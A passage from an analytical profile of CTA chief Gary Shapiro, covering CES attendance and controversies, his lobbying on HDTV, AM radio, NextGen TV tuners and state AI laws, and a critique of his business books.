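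For CES 2022, Shapiro's team had to choose between meeting in person during a surge of the Omicron variant and going a second year without an in-person show. They met in person and required masks, although some companies withdrew and the show closed a day early. Fox Business' *CES gadget show turnout falls more than 70% thanks to COVID* (2022) reported just over 40,000 people, and TSNN's *CES Rebounds With Strong Numbers, Delivers Largest Global Tech Event* (2023) later put the figure at 45,000. CTA lost money that year, but the show kept 2,300 exhibitors. Shapiro aimed for 100,000 people in 2023, and nearly 118,000 came. No one can know whether they would have come back after two years away. E3, which also had other problems, never held another in-person show after 2019.

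| Show | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 143,695 | Widescreen Review |
| 2009 | 113,085 | Next TV |
| 2015 | 176,676 | TSNN |
| 2016 | 177,393 | CE Pro |
| 2017 | 184,279 | TSNN |
| 2018 | 182,198 | Brown |
| 2020 | 171,268 | TSNN |
| 2021 | online only | – |
| 2022 | about 45,000 | TSNN |
| 2023 | 117,841 | TSNN |
| 2024 | 138,739 | TSNN |
| 2025 | 142,465 | Ryley |
| 2026 | 148,392 | Consumer Technology Association |

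Shapiro said he was proud of the show's growth in 2026 "during a challenging year for the trade show industry" (TWICE, *CES 2026 Draws Nearly 150,000 Attendees*, 2026). All of that growth came from US attendees. Foreign attendance fell from 57,401 to 55,841, but still made up 38 per cent of the total, about double its share in 2007. Total attendance remains almost a fifth below its peak.

In his October column, Shapiro wrote that recent shows had attracted "more than 150,000 business attendees". No audited CES has reached that number since 2020. The exaggeration is small, but Shapiro has spent years urging other organisers to publish only verified figures.

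### Disputes over awards and speakers

An organiser also decides who may exhibit, who speaks and which products win prizes. In January 2013 the technology site CNET ran the official Best of CES awards for the association. Its editors picked the Hopper, a video recorder from the satellite company Dish that could skip advertisements. CBS owned CNET and was suing Dish over the Hopper, so it made the editors choose another winner. CBS said the restriction covered only reviews of products involved in its lawsuits and left CNET's news coverage independent. In response, the association named the Hopper joint winner and dropped CNET as its awards partner. The association had an interest in the dispute because it had defended home recorders since the Betamax, but it was right that an award means little if a judge's parent company can veto the result.

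CTA's choice of keynote speakers was harder to defend. The main speakers it announced for January 2018 were all men, for the second year running, and campaigners for women's representation objected. CTA answered that a keynote speaker had to lead a large and well-known company, which left few women to choose from. Few women did lead big technology companies, but CTA had set the requirement itself. It added women to keynote panels that year, and after the show it publicised that more than 300 of its 1,079 speakers, a little under 30 per cent, had been women. In 2019 Ginni Rometty of IBM and Lisa Su of AMD gave keynotes of their own.

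The worst of these disputes began when CTA withdrew a 2019 Innovation Award in robotics and drones from the Osé, a sex toy made by the start-up Lora DiCarlo, and barred the product from the show. CTA first cited a rule against obscene or immoral entries, and later said the Osé did not fit any of its award categories.

Lora DiCarlo and its supporters accused CTA of a double standard, and the show's record supported them. *After Banning Sex Toy at CES, Officials Reverse Course* (Morris, 2019) notes that another sex toy maker had exhibited for years and had won a Best of CES award in 2016. An adult film studio also had a meeting room at the 2019 show. Lora DiCarlo had a booth at a nearby media event, where it put up large signs attacking the decision.

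CTA restored Lora DiCarlo's award on 8 May 2019. Its marketing chief, Jean Foster, admitted that CTA "did not handle this award properly" in the Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Presents Lora DiCarlo with CES 2019 Innovation Award* (2019), where CTA also repeated an earlier apology. That July it agreed to admit innovative sex-technology products to the health section for a one-year trial. It kept its ban on pornography and barred booth staff from wearing sexually revealing clothes. Lora DiCarlo exhibited at CES the following January.

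## Lobbying and books: the case he made for the industry

As a lobbyist, Shapiro argued that companies should be able to sell new products without asking permission, and that customers should decide which ones survive. He called this "permissionless innovation" when he testified to a House subcommittee in April 2024. In *Testimony of Gary Shapiro, CEO, Consumer Technology Association* (2024), he said that CTA does not ask any government to fund its industry, mandate its products or make consumers pay more for them. He accepted that government could step in when it has "a compelling reason". Shapiro's profile in TV Technology traces his outlook to the Betamax case, from which he concluded that the people who make films and programmes should not control the technology that delivers them.

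"We don't ask for money," Shapiro told Xconomy in 2013, but the association did want the government to pursue free-trade agreements, a route to citizenship for foreign science graduates, and patent reform. He also supported government funding of research. In April 2018, he credited it with a part in America's technological success in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Gary Shapiro, president and CEO, Consumer Technology Association*.

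He applied the same thinking to copyright and trade. According to his 2020 CTA biography, he was an early opponent of SOPA and PIPA, copyright bills meant to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. Film studios said they needed the bills, but Congress dropped them in 2012 after protests across the internet. He also opposed tariffs because they raise the price of components and finished goods, and he warned in the 2018 testimony that protectionism could damage the supply of parts for AI products.

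This programme mainly serves companies with something new to sell, especially manufacturers, who would otherwise pay for extra parts, royalties or import duties. The businesses that stand to lose are usually older ones, such as broadcasters and film studios. Shapiro tends to argue as if his members and their customers wanted the same thing. They often do on prices, but less often on safety or privacy, where buyers may not find out what they needed until something goes wrong.

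### High-definition television

High-definition television (HDTV) is the main case in which Shapiro wanted government to act. He had little choice, because televisions have to work with the signals that stations send over public airwaves. Manufacturers could not sell many sets until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, settled on a standard.

Shapiro was wary of federal money for HDTV in 1988 and put his effort into testing instead. The Advanced Television Test Center was an industry laboratory that compared the competing systems for the FCC. The HDTV Model Station, in Washington, let engineers learn to broadcast in the new format before ordinary stations had to. According to his Computer History Museum biography, Shapiro was a leader of the test centre and co-founded and chaired the model station. That biography is nearly word for word the same as CTA's,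 so it is not independent evidence.

The same biography credits him with leading the effort to end analogue broadcasting in 2009. While analogue signals continued, stations had to run two transmitters and many viewers had no reason to buy a digital set. A fixed date dealt with both problems. Shapiro may have pushed hard for one, but Congress already had its own reasons to set it. It wanted to auction some of the old frequencies and give others to the emergency services.

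Opponents of an analogue switch-off argued that it would make millions of working televisions useless without a converter box. This would fall hardest on people who relied on an aerial, many of whom were old or poor. Congress responded by subsidising the boxes. The switch-off in June 2009 drew fewer complaints than feared, according to TV Tech's *CTA Chief Criticizes NAB's Request to Mandate Support for NextGen TV*.

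Shapiro also led the opposition to a rule requiring digital tuners in new televisions. Most homes had cable or satellite, so many buyers would pay for a part they did not use. The FCC imposed the rule anyway in 2002, and the association lost its challenge in court. The FCC had the better argument, because every analogue-only set sold before 2009 might need a converter afterwards. Shapiro wanted the deadline but opposed a measure that made it easier to meet.

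His record on HDTV does not fit his later statement of principle very well. The cut-off made some consumers spend extra. The subsidy went to households rather than manufacturers, but households spent it on the industry's products. Still, the switch worked, and it is hard to see how it could have happened without a set date.

### AM radio in cars

Shapiro got on well with broadcasters for most of his career. Radio Ink's *Gary Shapiro Stepping Down as CTA CEO Later This Year* dates the break to his April 2024 testimony against the AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act. The bill would direct the Department of Transportation to require AM radio in all new passenger cars at no extra charge, according to TALKERS's *AM Radio Act Passes in the House* (2026). Shapiro acknowledged that his own association had begun a century earlier to promote AM radio.

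Some makers of electric cars had dropped AM tuners because the cars' motors and electrical parts interfere with the signal. Shielding fixes this but adds weight and cost. Shapiro argued that buyers should decide whether AM was worth it, and that a mandate would lock an old technology into cars permanently. He expected most models to keep AM anyway because drivers wanted it. If he was right, the mandate would cost most carmakers little, but it would also be less necessary.

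The broadcasters' main argument was about emergencies. Melody Spann Cooper, who runs two AM stations in Chicago, spoke for the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) at the same hearing. She said in *Statement of Melody Spann Cooper* (2024) that an AM signal can travel up to 700 miles and reaches places with no phone or FM signal. She said 77 radio stations, most of them AM, had backup power and equipment for national emergencies and could together reach more than 90 per cent of the population. She put car radios in the same class as seatbelts, airbags and reversing cameras.

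Shapiro replied with a CTA survey taken after a national test of the alert system in October 2023. It found that only 1 per cent of adults had received the alert through AM radio, while 95 per cent had received it by phone. He also listed seven conditions that would all have to be true for AM to be a driver's only source of a warning, including that the driver was already listening to AM and had no phone signal, FM, satellite radio or CB radio.

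The survey does not really rebut Spann Cooper's argument, which was about days when the phone network is down, because the network was working during the test. The seven conditions are also less independent than they look, since a storm that knocks out phone masts may well knock out the local FM station too. Shapiro made a stronger point when he asked why Congress would order a study of the alert system and impose the mandate in the same bill. Neither witness gave a figure for how many drivers have only AM to rely on in a disaster, which such a study should measure.

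Congress was mostly against him. Spann Cooper counted 247 House members as co-sponsors of the bill, and Radio World's *AM Radio Bill Bolstered in House Despite Warring Testimonies* reports that members at the hearing overwhelmingly supported it. By September 2025 Shapiro's tone had softened. In the Consumer Technology Association's *AM Radio for Every Vehicle Act Falls Short, CTA CEO Says* (2025), he thanked the committee for trying to negotiate a solution but still objected to the mandate.

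The House passed the bill by voice vote on 15 September 2026, according to WJR's *House Passes Bill to Keep AM Radio in Every Vehicle* (2026). It was not yet law on 12 November, when *Radio Races Capitol Hill's Lame Duck Clock to Pass AM Act* (Coats, 2026) reported that broadcasters hoped to get it through before the new Congress arrived. Support goes well beyond the radio business. AARP, which represents older Americans, found in May 2026 that 79 per cent of people aged 50 and over favoured requiring AM as a free feature. Support might be lower if the question mentioned a price.

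After the hearing Shapiro widened his attack, calling for radio stations to pay musicians more royalties and for the government to keep its limits on how many stations one company may own. Royalties at least pay for something that stations use, but the ownership limits simply restrict business, and his support for them looks more like pressure on an opponent than faith in markets.

### The next television standard

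The other fight with broadcasters was over ATSC 3.0, which they market as NextGen TV. It is the successor to the digital television standard that took over in 2009. The FCC says it could carry programmes to mobile screens and send emergency alerts to particular communities, but older televisions need a new tuner to receive it. In February 2025 the NAB asked the FCC to end broadcasts in the older standard by 2030 and to require televisions to include the new tuner.

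Shapiro objected to making everyone buy the technology, not to the technology itself. CTA told the FCC that it had co-founded the body behind the standard and had promoted the standard at CES. Shapiro said fewer than 10 per cent of Americans relied on antennas, so most buyers would pay for a tuner they did not need. He could also point out that the NAB had joined CTA in opposing a tuner mandate in 2017.

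Broadcasters had little reason to invest in a signal few people could receive, while viewers had little reason to buy a tuner for a signal that carried little new. By early 2025 the new broadcasts were available to three quarters of American households, but Pearl TV, a group that promotes the standard, estimated that only about 14 million devices able to receive them would have shipped by the end of 2024.

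A mandate can break this kind of deadlock. In the 1960s the government made manufacturers add a dial for UHF channels, which many sets could not receive. RBR's *CTA Fighting Plan For Mandatory NEXTGEN TV Tuners* calls this "a game-changer", although the benefits took about a decade to arrive and cable television helped. The UHF rule is probably the best precedent against Shapiro's view that a good product needs no mandate. In TV Tech's *Jerald Fritz*, Fritz, a former broadcasting executive, compared CTA's position to holding back new 5G phones until every 3G customer could use the network. This comparison is weaker than the UHF precedent because nobody was stopping manufacturers from selling NextGen sets.

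Broadcasters also accused television makers of a conflict of interest. Many televisions now come with free, ad-supported streaming channels, and some manufacturers run such channels themselves, so they compete with local stations for viewers and advertisers. Shapiro answered that he had never heard a member give this as a reason to oppose a mandate, according to TV Tech's *CTA Blasts Pearl TV's 'Conflict of Interest' Claims*. That may be true, but members could act on the incentive without mentioning it to him.

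However, the cost of the tuner is enough to explain their opposition, and some groups that don't sell televisions agreed with them. Public Knowledge and Consumer Reports joined New America's filing against the NAB's plan, *5/7 Joint Comments Opposing NAB Petition for a Mandatory Transition* (2025), which accused the broadcasters of putting profits and control ahead of the public.

Shapiro has been winning this dispute so far. In October 2025 the FCC proposed letting stations choose when to end the older broadcasts, with no fixed date and no tuner mandate, according to TV Tech's *FCC Approves NextGen TV Proposal to Give Broadcasters More Flexibility*. The FCC did not rule out a mandate, and NewscastStudio's *CTA urges FCC to reject ATSC 3.0 tuner mandate in new filing* reports that CTA was still arguing against one in January 2026. By November 2026 broadcasters were divided. Butts (2026) reports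 in *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* that Sinclair, a large station owner, wanted a coordinated national switch-off, while low-power stations wanted a voluntary one.

Shapiro has consistently opposed tuner mandates, but he has changed sides on switch-off dates. Before 2009, a deadline helped his members sell expensive new sets. Now the tuner adds cost to a product that keeps getting cheaper. He can reasonably defend the change by saying that viewers could see the improvement in HDTV and wanted it. But that is a judgement about two products, and a general rule against government forcing technology on people would have counted against both deadlines.

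### Artificial intelligence

In 2018 Shapiro told Congress that the United States did not need "a high-profile, top-down initiative" to lead in AI. He asked for light regulation and help for workers who lost their jobs to automation. By 2025 states were writing their own AI laws. In a letter to Senate leaders on 24 June, signed by Shapiro, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) defended a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. Shapiro argued that more than 1,000 state and local bills, many of them contradictory, would overwhelm small companies with compliance costs. States could still punish fraud or discrimination under laws that applied to every technology. He cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of the 1990s as a precedent, but that law restricted taxes and left states free to regulate in other ways.

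Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports replied in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* that Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to protect consumers from new harms and would now stop the states from doing it. She identified the main weakness in the plan, which would end state protections immediately in exchange for federal ones that Congress had not written. The U.S. Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), and a second attempt to block state laws also failed. In the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says* (2025), Shapiro then welcomed President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In January 2026 he signed a coalition letter that asked for less, a temporary override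 of "certain" state laws, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more by June.

### The books

Shapiro has also made his case in four books and, by CTA's count in 2020, more than 1,000 opinion pieces. The biography that accompanied his 2018 testimony calls the first two books "CTA's New York Times best-sellers", so the association evidently saw them as part of its own work.

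*The Comeback* (2011) starts from the premise that the United States is the most innovative country in the world and asks how it can stay that way. Shapiro wrote it for policymakers, and its answers are close to the association's lobbying agenda. On skilled immigration, for example, he wanted foreign students to be able to stay and work after American universities had trained them. His argument does not depend on the numbers, but he overstated them when he told Xconomy that most American graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were foreign-born and not citizens. That was about right for engineering doctorates but far too high for degrees as a whole.

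Shapiro said that hundreds of readers had told him the book changed their lives or their children's, and that some had gone back to finish a degree. This persuaded him that he was also writing for people outside government. *Ninja Innovation* (2013) offers ten strategies to individuals and companies, and he recommended it to young people thinking of starting a business. Its advice includes building a team whose members have different strengths, taking risks and learning from mistakes. He uses the defeat of COMDEX as an example in the epilogue.

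The title refers to the spies and saboteurs of feudal Japan. Shapiro has a black belt in taekwondo, a Korean martial art, and Xconomy's interviewer, Wade Roush, wrote that he "squeezes the martial-arts-warrior metaphor for all it's worth". The metaphor gives readers a memorable picture of a small group beating a larger opponent through speed and surprise, which suits a start-up. But most of the advice would apply equally well to a football team or a good hospital. Stealth and deception set ninjas apart, and a business that needs its customers' trust can't build much of a strategy on them. Ninjas also often worked for the samurai, which fits poorly with the book's theme of challenging the powerful.

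*Ninja Future* (2019) moves from strategy to forecasting, describing coming technologies, such as AI and driverless cars, and how businesses should adapt to them. Driverless cars show the appeal and the risk of this approach. In his 2018 testimony, Shapiro said they might eliminate more than 90 per cent of accidents caused by human error. Computers do not get drunk or tired, but they can make mistakes that a human driver would not, so his figure is closer to a best case than a prediction.

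*Pivot or Die* (2024) is for leaders who have to decide when to change course. Shapiro describes four kinds of change: those start-ups make while looking for a workable business, those that follow a failure, those forced by outside events, and those a company makes while it is still doing well. CES's move online in January 2021 was a forced change and a good example of adapting quickly, though the return to Las Vegas a year later suggests that the in-person show was very hard to replace.

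The three business books rely heavily on people and companies that did well. Such examples can explain how a strategy works, but they can't establish that it improves a company's chances, because they tend to omit companies that tried the same thing and failed. Shapiro had seen plenty of failures. He told Xconomy that the association had counted 50 companies with tablets at CES in 2013 and that they would not all survive. He also accepted that an innovator sometimes loses to a company that copies and improves its product, but he still thought it was better to be the innovator. Testing that advice would require comparing innovators with copiers, including those that went out of business.
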